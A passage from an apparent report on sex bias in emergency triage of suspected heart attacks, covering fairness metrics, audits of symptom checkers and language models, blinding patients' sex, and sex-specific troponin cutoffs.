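| High band | 200 patients, 84 ill | 100 patients, 42 ill |
| Low band | 800 patients, 16 ill | 900 patients, 18 ill |
| Share of the high band who are ill | 42% | 42% |
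| Share of the low band who are ill | 2% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 16% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 12.9% | 6.2% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, so a patient in the high band has a 42% risk of a heart attack whether they are a man or a woman. But the low band contains 18 of the 60 women having a heart attack and 16 of the 100 men, so the system misses ill women almost twice as often as ill men. Checking calibration doesn't reveal this difference because it compares men and women within a band rather than among all patients having a heart attack.

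Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. If 6% of women are ill, a system that gave every woman a score of 6% would be calibrated for women but could not tell ill women from healthy ones.

Miss rates are harder to measure precisely because they are calculated only from patients who are ill. With 100 ill men and 60 ill women, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from about zero to 28 points. An audit of 2,000 patients would therefore be barely big enough to detect even a gap this large.

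### Why the tests conflict

Suppose the developer wants to cut the women's miss rate to 16%. The system would have to catch about 50 of the 60 heart attacks in women instead of 42. If it can't tell which women in the low band are having heart attacks, it would have to move 420 of them up to catch 8 more. The high band would then contain 520 women, about 10% of them having heart attacks, and "high band" would mean a much lower risk for a woman than for a man. The developer could also equalise the miss rates by moving about 33 men down to the low band, but the system would then miss 14 more heart attacks in men without catching any more in women.

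Chouldechova proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of the high band who are ill, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, which is the share of healthy patients in the high band. For any system,

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For the men in the example, this gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.58/0.42 × 0.84, or 12.9%, and for the women, 0.06/0.94 × 0.58/0.42 × 0.70, or 6.2%. If *v* is the same for both sexes but *p* differs, *m* and *f* cannot both be the same for men and women.

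Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

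Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of ill people is the same in both groups, and the average score of healthy people is the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the illness is equally common in both groups. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

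In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it. If ill people have an average score of *x* and healthy people an average of *y*, then ill × *x* + healthy × *y* = ill, and so ill/healthy = *y*/(1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for men and women, the ratio of ill to healthy people is also the same, so the base rates are equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a geometric version of this proof. In the example, ill men have an average score of 35.6% and ill women 30%.

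The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a nurse's judgement. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids it by requiring calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decision based on it. In triage, a system could report accurate risks but send women to the emergency department at a lower risk than men. A man and a woman with the same risk would then sometimes get different advice.

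### Which test suits triage

Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so the choice of test depends on what patients are owed in triage.

If patients with the same symptoms should be treated the same, the natural choice is the swap test, which changes only a patient's recorded sex and checks whether the triage result changes. It comes closest to detecting direct discrimination, but it is least useful where sex is medically relevant.

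Calibration matters most if a risk score should mean the same thing for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calibration for a score that a doctor reads with a single cutoff in mind. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that without it, clinicians would have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently.

If every ill person deserves the same chance of being found, miss rates should be equal for women and men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests this standard for screening tests that lead to a second look, such as heart attack triage. An ECG and a troponin test can soon correct a false alarm, but a patient wrongly sent home may never have either. Unequal miss rates are therefore the most worrying group difference. The best remedy is better prediction, for example by giving sweating more weight in women, because it catches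 more ill women with fewer added false alarms than other remedies.

Equal false alarm rates matter less in triage than in court, where a false alarm can deprive someone of their freedom. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false alarm rates to measure fairness at all.

None of these tests checks whether men and women get the right care. A system that missed half of all heart attacks in both sexes could pass every test. In the example, the low band's 2% risk is about equal to the cutoff for urgent care calculated earlier, so by that standard even patients in the low band should go to the emergency department.

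### Who counts as ill?

One model that Young and Matthews tested looked fair on one test and unfair on another. At each urgency level, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But when changing only a patient's gender changed the model's rating, the female version was rated less urgent about twice as often as the male version. These changes may have been too rare to affect the overall figures, but hospital admission may also be a flawed measure of illness. If the model underrated women's urgency and doctors admitted too few women, the two biases would partly cancel out and the gap in admissions would look small.

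The nurse's triage level is the easiest benchmark to obtain, and Young and Matthews measured their models' undertriage against it. But suppose nurses put 80 of 100 women having a heart attack at level 2 and 20 at level 3. A system that copied the nurses would get a perfect score, while one that put all 100 women at level 2 would appear to overtriage 20 of them. One advantage of the nurse's level over later outcomes is that the nurse saw how the patient looked and behaved on arrival.

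Hospital admission is a doctor's decision, which can be biased too. Treatment can also make a correct urgent rating look like a mistake, because a patient whom staff treat within minutes may never need intensive care. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) argues that someone whose high risk fell because of treatment should not count as a false alarm.

The final diagnosis is closest to the illness itself, but doctors can diagnose only the heart attacks they test for. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) identifies under-testing as a source of label bias. Patients in the low band are likely to have fewer tests. If another 10 women in the example's low band had undiagnosed heart attacks, the true risk for women in that band would be 3.1% and the women's miss rate 40%, but the recorded figures would still be 2% and 30%.

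Researchers can reduce this problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on the original decisions, such as the sensitive troponin test in the Edinburgh study or the death records in the Western Australian one.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues recommend asking clinicians who don't know the patient's sex to triage the original and swapped notes again. This would keep the reviewers' assumptions about women from affecting the benchmark, but the assumptions of the nurse who wrote the notes could still affect it.

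## What audits of symptom checkers and language models have found

### Three symptom checkers and two heart cases

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, tested three current products, Isabel, Docus and Ada, much as David Watkins had tested Babylon's symptom checker. Isabel takes a typed description of symptoms and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. Docus is a chatbot that labels each diagnosis with a probability such as "high" or "moderate".

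On 25 and 26 March 2026, the researchers entered four invented cases into each product, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both Americans in their forties. Two of the cases were acute coronary syndrome, both with nausea and breathlessness. One also had chest pressure spreading down the left arm, and the other had tiredness, an aching jaw and upper back pain but no chest pain. The remaining two cases were a clot in the lung and a panic attack.

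| Product and case | John | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel, chest pressure | Heart attack 1st | Heart attack 3rd, behind pneumonia and angina |
| Isabel, no chest pain | Heart attack 3rd | Heart attack 1st |
| Isabel, lung clot | Collapsed lung 1st, clot 2nd | Same |
| Isabel, panic attack | Heart attack 5th, panic attack 18th | Heart attack 7th, panic attack 18th |
| Docus, chest pressure | Acute coronary syndrome: high | Same |
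| Docus, no chest pain | Acute coronary syndrome: high | Acute coronary syndrome: moderate |
| Docus, lung clot | Collapsed lung 1st, clot 2nd | Clot 1st, collapsed lung 2nd |
| Docus, panic attack | Panic attack 1st; acute coronary syndrome 2nd, moderate | Panic attack 1st; acute coronary syndrome 3rd, moderate to low |
| Ada, chest pressure | Heart attack 1st, 50%; unstable angina 2nd, 8% | Heart attack 1st, 40%; unstable angina 2nd, 10% |
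| Ada, no chest pain | Hyperventilation 1st, 20%; heart attack 3rd, 6% | Hyperventilation 1st, 30%; heart attack 5th, 3% |
| Ada, lung clot | Clot 1st, 30%; heart attack 3rd, 10% | Heart attack 1st, 20%; clot 3rd, 10% |
| Ada, panic attack | Panic attack 1st, 40% | Same |

In the six pairs where the patient had acute coronary syndrome, the software rated the heart problem lower for Jane four times, higher once, and the same once. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because if each of the five differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur more than a third of the time. The one result in Jane's favour is also smaller than it looks, because Isabel's first suggestion for John was a tear in a coronary artery, which is itself a cause of heart attacks.

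A different ranking matters for triage only if it leads to different advice, and the advice differed in only one of the six pairs. For the symptoms without chest pain, Docus told John it was crucial to seek immediate medical attention and told Jane it was important to seek medical evaluation promptly. It also described the same symptoms as typical of males in John's report and of women in Jane's. Ada labeled each patient's top diagnosis "urgent care" and heart attack "emergency care". Isabel gives no advice on urgency.

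Some of the differences in probability may be justified. Ada's 6% and 3% have the same two-to-one ratio as the recorded outcomes of men and women with chest pain in Western Australia. Both are above the 2% cutoff for urgent care calculated earlier, so a program that used it would send both patients to hospital.

The main limit of the audit is that Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case once. Docus writes new text every time, so a second run for John might have returned "moderate". They always entered John first, and Ada's questions differed slightly between the two patients. In the panic attack case, Ada recorded chest pain as a separate symptom for Jane but only tense chest muscles for John. The researchers treat their results as hypotheses to test with repeated runs.

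### Chest pain in five language models

Young and Matthews gave five language models 18,714 patient descriptions built from the Boston emergency records, using four different prompts, and collected 374,275 triage levels. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, tended to undertriage women, and both did so most strongly for chest pain.

With the standard prompt, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. A standard calculation puts the true ratio between about 5 and 17, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8. Young and Matthews spread their cases across eight types of complaint. If chest pain made up an eighth of the pairs, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of chest pain pairs and the man as less urgent in about 1%.

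DeepSeek's ratios were lower for other complaints: 3.9 for neurological symptoms, 2.4 for abdominal pain, 2.0 for breathing problems and 1.45 for psychiatric symptoms. Young and Matthews had predicted that psychiatric cases would show as much bias as chest pain, but this was not true of either model.

Across all complaints, the five models differed in the size and direction of the effect. In the table below, the net gap, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did. For example, DeepSeek's 12.0% flip rate consists of 8.2% against the woman and 3.8% against the man, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points.

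| Model | Flip rate | Undertriage ratio, women to men (95% interval) | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 points against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 points against women |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 0.5 points against men |
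| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 1.8 points against men |

The gaps for GPT and Mistral could easily be due to chance. Nemotron changed its answer in more than 40% of pairs, almost as often in one direction as in the other, so its triage levels were unstable for everyone. Young and Matthews reran identical cases only on Gemini, so it is unknown how many of Nemotron's changes were noise.

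All five models also made a larger mistake, unrelated to the swap. They rarely used level 1, the most urgent. Nurses had put 16.8% of the patients at level 1, while Gemini put 1.6% there and placed 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. This may be partly because the descriptions left out how ill the patient looked. Gemini matched the nurse's exact level in 44% of cases, the best result of the five, but it still showed a gap against women, so choosing the most accurate model would not have avoided the problem.

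### Name or recorded sex?

The main test changed both the patient's first name and the recorded sex. Young and Matthews then tested each change separately on DeepSeek and Gemini, using all 9,346 pairs. In one version, they changed only the sex entry and pronouns, so some records described a man called Keisha. In another version, they changed only the name, to another name common for the same sex and race.

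In DeepSeek, changing only the recorded sex gave a ratio of 1.57, and changing only the name gave 1.02, which is close to even. Changing both gave 2.15. The recorded sex therefore produces much of the bias, and a matching name seems to strengthen it.

The Gemini results are harder to interpret. The ratio was 1.00 when only the sex entry changed, 0.82 when only the name changed and 1.34 when both changed, so Young and Matthews conclude that the bias comes from the combination. But changing both flipped fewer answers (11.7%) than changing only the sex entry (19.2%) or only the name (18.5%). They suggest that the model answers more consistently when the name matches the sex entry.

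Some of Gemini's flips may reflect a change of server rather than the changes to the records. Its extra tests ran through a different company's servers from the main audit. The reported number of answers is just enough for one answer to each altered record, so the answers to the original records must have come from the main run. DeepSeek used the same server throughout, and its flip rates for the three versions were all between 9.9% and 12.0%. The Gemini breakdown is therefore weak evidence about how names and sex combine.

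### Step-by-step reasoning made triage worse

Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answers, and Young and Matthews expected it to reduce flips. They prompted each model to assess the main complaint, then the vital signs, then the resources the patient would need, before choosing a triage level.

Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, as measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.01 because it put 93% of patients at level 1. GPT-4.1-Nano's fell from 0.46 to 0.27. Flip rates rose from 12.0% to 57.5% in DeepSeek, from 12.7% to 46.9% in Mistral and from 9.9% to 46.9% in GPT. Gemini's flip rate stayed at about 12% only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

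Prompting DeepSeek to reason step by step roughly doubled its net gap against women, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, because there were many more flips. Its undertriage ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would have concluded that the prompt made DeepSeek fairer. In GPT, the same prompt produced a net gap of about 3.5 points against men.

Young and Matthews think that when the models listed risk factors, they treated each one as another reason for urgency. Parsing errors could also have contributed, because a long answer contains several numbers, and a program that picked out the wrong one would lower agreement and raise the flip rate. The result covers only one generic prompt. A prompt that explained the triage scale in detail, or a model trained to reason before it answers, might do better.

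### A model trained to copy nurses

The models in that audit had no special training in triage. Guerra-Adames and colleagues, in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to reproduce nurses' decisions, including any bias in them. They used 144,888 adult admissions to the Bordeaux hospital from 2016 to 2021. They trained the model on half of these and swapped the patient's sex in the other half.

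In the Bordeaux records, the female version of a case was more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level, by 1.1 percentage points (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3), and the flip rate was 8.4%. The same test on the Boston records found a net gap of 2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7) and a flip rate of 28.2%. Young and Matthews quote 2.1% for Bordeaux, from an earlier version of the study. That matches the sum of two results, 1.3 points when the patient was changed from male to female and 0.8 when changed from female to male. The current version averages the two because they measure the same gap.

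On the same scale, the bias Young and Matthews found is close to the one in Bordeaux, except in DeepSeek. They describe theirs as much larger, but they compare ratios with a percentage. The Bordeaux flips correspond to an undertriage ratio of about 1.3, compared with 1.34 for Gemini, and the Bordeaux net gaps of 1.1 and 2.2 points are on either side of Gemini's 1.7.

The Bordeaux result is better evidence about the hospital's records than about any product, since nobody proposes to use that model for triage. The gap was largest at level 3, where nurses have the most room for judgement. It appeared mainly in cases that female nurses had triaged and was close to zero for male nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a real pattern from the records, because random errors would not depend on who did the triage. But male nurses handled fewer than a quarter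 of the cases, so the estimate for them is less precise.

The study left out patients at level 1 in Bordeaux and at level 5 in Boston. The Boston notes came from discharge summaries, which staff write after triage. The researchers removed the sections a triage nurse could not have known about, but the remaining wording may still reflect later events. They also trained the model only once, so they could not check whether a second run would give the same gap.

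### Diagnoses, guessed sex and other patient groups

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at diagnosis instead of urgency. Clinicians wrote 50 cases from 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial work-up. The researchers gave the cases to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, ten times per setting.

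When models had to assign a sex to a patient whose case did not mention it, ChatGPT chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 36%. The paper's results section reports that all four models labelled every cardiology patient male, which would fit the stereotype of a heart patient, but its discussion section lists cardiology among the specialties that models often labelled female. Each specialty had only one or two cases, so this discrepancy matters little. When allowed to abstain, ChatGPT always did, and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases.

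The researchers then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At a medium level of randomness, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for ChatGPT. The differences were smaller than these figures may suggest, because one changed diagnosis was enough to count. In most models, the average overlap corresponds to lists that shared at least four of their five diagnoses.

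Part of the difference is also probably noise. Tsintsiper and colleagues combined ten runs into each list but did not report how much two lists for the same sex would differ. The overlap between ChatGPT's lists for men and women fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as they increased the randomness, which is what noise would produce. Without a same-sex baseline, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from sex.

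Other audits have examined sex alongside many other characteristics. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 emergency cases for *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 24 versions of each case, one with no description of the patient's background and 23 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "transgender woman". They asked four questions about each version, including whether the case was urgent, and collected 432,000 answers.

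The demographic labels had little effect on urgency. Across all models combined, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were slightly more likely to get an urgent rating, by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Women in general were not among these groups. The labels had a much larger effect on recommendations for a mental health assessment. GPT-4o recommended one for transgender men 41% more often than for patients with no label.

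A larger version of the study, with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models in this version recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than for others. A triage tool with a similar bias could treat a heart problem as a psychiatric one, but neither version of the study tested that.

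Two audits using medical images included newer models and found very small effects of sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared accuracy for men and women in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 36 comparisons using text alone, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One favoured men and the other favoured women.

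*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended slightly less invasive treatment for women, by 0.010 to 0.015 of a step on the study's scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect. The audit did not test triage, where sex has more influence because the model has a few vague symptoms to go on instead of an image.

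### Why the audits disagree

Undertriage of women varies by model. Given identical cases and prompts, DeepSeek undertriaged women more than twice as often as men, while Mistral was close to even. There is no simple rule for predicting which models will do this. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases by adding one detail at a time about race, language, insurance or living conditions, but did not vary sex. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently more stable in the triage levels they assigned. The most stable was a small model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. It changed its triage level in 5.3% of comparisons, compared with 16.0% before that training.

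Young and Matthews also told the models to judge only clinical severity and ignore age, gender, race and name. Gemini's undertriage ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, and DeepSeek's barely changed. In GPT-4.1-Nano, the flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and the net gap became about 4 points against men. The instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the details it was meant to ignore. Developers therefore cannot assume that such an instruction helps, and an audit using one prompt does not carry over to a product that uses another.

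An audit's results depend on the symptoms and ages in its test cases. Because DeepSeek's bias was concentrated in chest pain, an audit with more chest pain cases would report a larger overall gap. Gemini's undertriage ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for older patients. Wong's headache case showed the opposite pattern, with a gap that disappeared in older patients, but both patterns can be true. Gemini's pattern is also the opposite of one found in Korean hospitals, where the treatment gap was larger among younger heart attack patients. So an auditor who tested only the groups that doctors are known to fail could miss the software's worst results.

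An audit's results can depend on the form of answer it requires. Omar and colleagues offered the models only two levels of urgency, so their study would not have detected smaller shifts, such as from level 3 to level 4 on a five-level scale. Wong required a diagnosis and an action in a single reply, and suggests that this may exaggerate the effect of sex, because the model cannot ask about weight or medicines and has little else to distinguish one patient from another. Tsintsiper and colleagues found that models that guessed a patient's sex when forced to choose mostly declined to guess when they had the option.

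Most of the models in these audits were also cheap, fast versions or are now more than a year old, so the results may not apply to the strongest models, which more and more people consult directly about their symptoms.

### From written cases to patients

Nobody was treated on the basis of these answers. Young and Matthews argue that their results are a lower bound on bias in real encounters, because a written case leaves out a patient's manner and conversation, which can also trigger stereotypes. But the results could instead overstate that bias, because a written case also leaves out grey skin, sweating and laboured breathing, which show a nurse that a woman is seriously ill whatever the nurse expects of women.

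Evidence from human staff suggests that written cases can exaggerate the effect of a patient's sex. The gap between men and women was much larger when French staff rated a written case than when Western Australian nurses triaged real patients, though the comparison is rough.

Of 1,000 women with chest pain in Western Australia, about 45 had acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days. If software with a bias like DeepSeek's gave 8% of women a less urgent level than otherwise identical men, and did so as often for ill women as for healthy ones, it would affect three or four of those 45. Some of them would still be at level 2, and nurses would correct the level for others after seeing them. The rest would wait longer for an ECG.

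The estimate assumes that the errors fall evenly among women. They would do less harm if the model mostly downgraded women who were plainly well, and more if it mostly downgraded women with vague symptoms, because a nurse is least likely to catch those errors.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues made a similar projection for France and warned readers not to rely on it. Women make about 10 million emergency visits a year there, so a rate of 1.1% would mean about 110,000 less urgent ratings. The figure assumes that nurses' ratings follow the same pattern as a model's predictions. It also counts a sprained ankle moved between the two least urgent levels the same as a missed heart attack. The average effect was about a hundredth of a level per patient.

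Harm is also harder to predict for a symptom checker than for a hospital tool, because no nurse reviews its advice. A user with chest pain might call an ambulance after reading "crucial" and wait until morning after reading "important", or might respond to both the same way. Khan and Paasche-Orlow did not test whether the wording changes what users do.

Researchers could replace most of these assumptions with data from hospitals that already use triage software. Omar's team plans to pilot models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Young and Matthews recommend that hospitals record each software suggestion alongside the level the nurse finally assigned. If the records also included the time of the first ECG, they would show whether the software's suggestions had made women who turned out to be having a heart attack wait longer.

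## Whether a triage system should use the patient's sex

The simplest way to stop software from downgrading women is to withhold the patient's sex. DeepSeek undertriaged women with chest pain far more often than men, which it could not have done without some indication of the patient's sex. Opponents reply that women's hearts, blood test results and risks differ from men's, so a program without this information will misjudge some women too.

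### The case for leaving it out

A patient's sex seldom changes the right triage decision. Most people with worrying chest pain are above the low cutoff at which urgent care becomes worthwhile, even if a woman's risk is half a man's. The records that triage programs learn from also omit many of women's heart attacks, so part of the difference in risk that the programs learn is an error. Leaving sex out is easy to verify, because an auditor can inspect what the hospital sends to the software.

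The Dutch telephone service's triage program already ignores the caller's sex, and researchers judged the resulting triage too cautious for women, if anything.

A hospital that hides sex from its software should still record it. Otherwise nobody could compare the miss rates for men and women, and a program that failed women would go unnoticed.

### What blinding did to five language models

Young and Matthews tested this remedy by deleting the line that gave each patient's name, age and sex, and changing the pronouns to "they", so the models saw only the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The table shows each figure before and after these changes. Weighted kappa measures agreement with nurses.

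| Model | Flip rate | Undertriage ratio, women to men | Agreement with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% → 0.5% | 1.34 → 1.22 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 0.99 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.9% | 2.15 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% → 13.5% | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% → 63.5% | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.21 |

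Blinding worked best for Gemini. Its flip rate fell to about the level that Young and Matthews measured when they reran identical cases, and it agreed with the nurses almost as often as before. The remaining ratio of 1.22 comes from fewer than 50 pairs, so it means little.

Blinding removed DeepSeek's bias against women but did not change its flip rate. Without the name, sex and pronouns, the man's and woman's versions of a case are identical, so any remaining flips come from the model giving different answers to the same text. DeepSeek did so in almost 12% of pairs and Nemotron in more than 60%, even though both ran at temperature zero. Such flips should split about evenly, so the ratio of 1.00 was close to inevitable.

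This also means the test cannot detect clues that stand in for sex. A blinded record might still list a contraceptive pill or a prostate drug, and a nurse may have described a woman's pain differently from a man's. Both versions of the case contain the same clue, so a model that treats it as a sign of lower urgency will rate both equally low. Young and Matthews cite work by Zhang in which clues in clinical text triggered bias in emergency triage after the researchers removed explicit identifiers.

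Young and Matthews found a ratio of 1.25 in DeepSeek when they removed the name and sex but kept the age. They conclude that age, alone or combined with the symptoms, accounts for the rest of the bias. But they calculated the ratio by comparing each blinded case with its original, which still had a name and sex, so the 1.25 may reflect bias in the original ratings. It can't be compared with the 1.00, which comes from comparing two blinded cases. Two blinded versions that kept the age would also have been identical, so age could not have caused a difference between their ratings.

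A better check for clues that stand in for sex would compare real men and women. Auditors could run the blinded system on past patients and calculate the miss rate for each sex. They could also train a second program to predict patients' sex from the blinded records. If its predictions were accurate, the records would contain clues to sex that the triage model could use.

Blinding also reduced accuracy somewhat, especially in DeepSeek and Nemotron. Some of the loss probably came from removing age, which matters a great deal in heart disease, so a hospital that hides patients' sex should still include their age.

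### A score that ignored sex and failed women

The best evidence against leaving sex out comes from the GRACE score (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events), which is widely used and has never included sex. Doctors use it to estimate how likely a patient with acute coronary syndrome is to die. According to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, the original 2003 version used eight factors: age, heart rate, blood pressure, signs of heart failure, kidney function, cardiac arrest on arrival, changes in the ST segment, and raised levels of the proteins that damaged heart muscle releases.

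Researchers developed the GRACE 2.0 risk score mostly in men, according to *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022). Wenzl and colleagues tested the score on 420,781 British and Swiss patients who had acute coronary syndrome without ST-segment elevation (European Medical Journal, *Sex-Specific Risk Stratification in Non-ST-segment Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome*). GRACE 2.0 underestimated women's risk of dying in hospital and tended to put women wrongly in the low-to-intermediate risk group (American College of Cardiology, *Sex-Specific Evaluation and Redevelopment of GRACE Score in NSTE-ACS*, 2022).

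A triage score can disadvantage women even if it doesn't use the patient's sex. A formula fitted mostly to men gives each warning sign the weight it has in men, so it will underestimate women's risk if a sign is more dangerous for them. A score that gives points for raised heart proteins can also underestimate women's risk, because women tend to have lower levels.

Wenzl and colleagues used machine learning to build GRACE 3.0, a new version of the score that takes sex differences into account. It moved enough women into the high-risk group to matter for their care. It still ranked men's risk better, with an area under the curve of 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women in patients from outside the data used to build it.

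This result weakens the claim that software cannot lower a woman's urgency rating if it ignores her sex. However, GRACE applies to patients doctors have already diagnosed, so the result does not show that a program should use sex at triage, before the diagnosis is known.

### Separate troponin cutoffs

Troponin testing is the clearest case for using the patient's sex. Healthy women have less troponin than healthy men, so a single cutoff is too high for women and too low for men. In the newest version of one common test, the cutoff for women is half the cutoff for men.

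In August 2026, the main international heart societies made separate limits for women and men part of the definition of heart muscle injury, which every heart attack diagnosis requires. Their statement, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), says this is necessary to avoid systematic bias against women. The previous definition only recommended separate limits, according to *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, 2026).

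*Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes a case that shows the danger of relying on one test. A 47-year-old woman in British Columbia went to hospital with squeezing chest pain that spread down her arm. Doctors told her her troponin was too low for a heart attack, and they considered her low risk because of her age. She insisted on more testing, and an angiogram showed a 90% blockage in one artery. Favaro does not report her troponin level, so it is unclear whether a lower cutoff would have flagged her.

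Troponin levels vary with age as well as sex. Mills and colleagues consider the age differences just as important, but studies of healthy people have included too few of the youngest and oldest adults to set reliable limits by age.

### Did finding more women improve their outcomes?

Identifying more women with heart muscle damage did not improve their outcomes in the first year. The best evidence comes from High-STEACS, a Scottish trial in which hospitals switched at randomly assigned times to a more sensitive test with separate cutoffs for women and men. The new test identified many more women with heart damage. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that, after adjustment, the rate at which women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year was 1.11 times the rate before the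 switch, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.33.

One reason is that many of the extra women did not have a standard heart attack. The new test identified 1,470 women whom the old one had missed, and doctors agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of them. Only 401 (32%) had a heart attack caused by a ruptured or eroded fatty deposit. About 195 had a heart attack because another illness starved the heart of oxygen, and the rest had heart damage from other causes, which no randomised trial has established how to treat.

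Doctors also continued to treat women less than men, even when the diagnosis was clear. After the switch, 53% of women with a standard heart attack had angiography, compared with 73% of men. *Sex Differences in Myocardial Injury*, a study of emergency patients who had troponin tests, found that hospitals admitted women with heart damage less often than men, and that the women had a higher adjusted risk of later heart attacks and heart failure. An outside expert quoted in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* said that a better test cannot help patients whose doctors do not act on the result.

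The Scottish trial also changed the test and the cutoffs together. Of the 1,470 extra women, 901 had levels above 26 nanograms per litre, the single cutoff for the new test, so the better test would have found them without a separate cutoff for women. The lower women's cutoff added the other 569. Within a year, 13.0% of these 569 had another heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 13.4% of the 901 and 2% of women without heart damage. The lower cutoff therefore found women who were at risk, although the trial did not show that finding them helped.

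A second trial, CODE-MI, isolates the effect of the cutoff. Hospitals switch in random order to a lower cutoff for women, while the cutoff for men stays the same. The first laboratories switched in February 2020, according to The Daily Scan (2020), a hospital group's news site. The trial was planned to include 24,000 patients and finish in March 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Hs-cTn*, a copy of the trial's registration. The investigators do not appear to have published results as of December 2026.

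The benefit of separate cutoffs may also depend on the test. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* cites a study of 2,734 patients in which separate limits for troponin T, a different form of the protein from the one measured in Scotland, changed the diagnosis of only two women and one man. Mills and colleagues expect separate limits to have a larger effect with the latest troponin T test, which can measure the low levels found in healthy women.

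### Setting urgency before naming a diagnosis

A program can use sex when it lists possible diagnoses and still ignore it when it sets the urgency. The Emergency Severity Index works much like this, since a nurse who suspects a heart problem assigns level 2 without estimating how likely a heart attack is. In Wong's headache experiment, a program that first set the urgency from the blurred vision and morning nausea would have given the 25-year-old man and woman the same advice, whatever diagnosis it then suggested.

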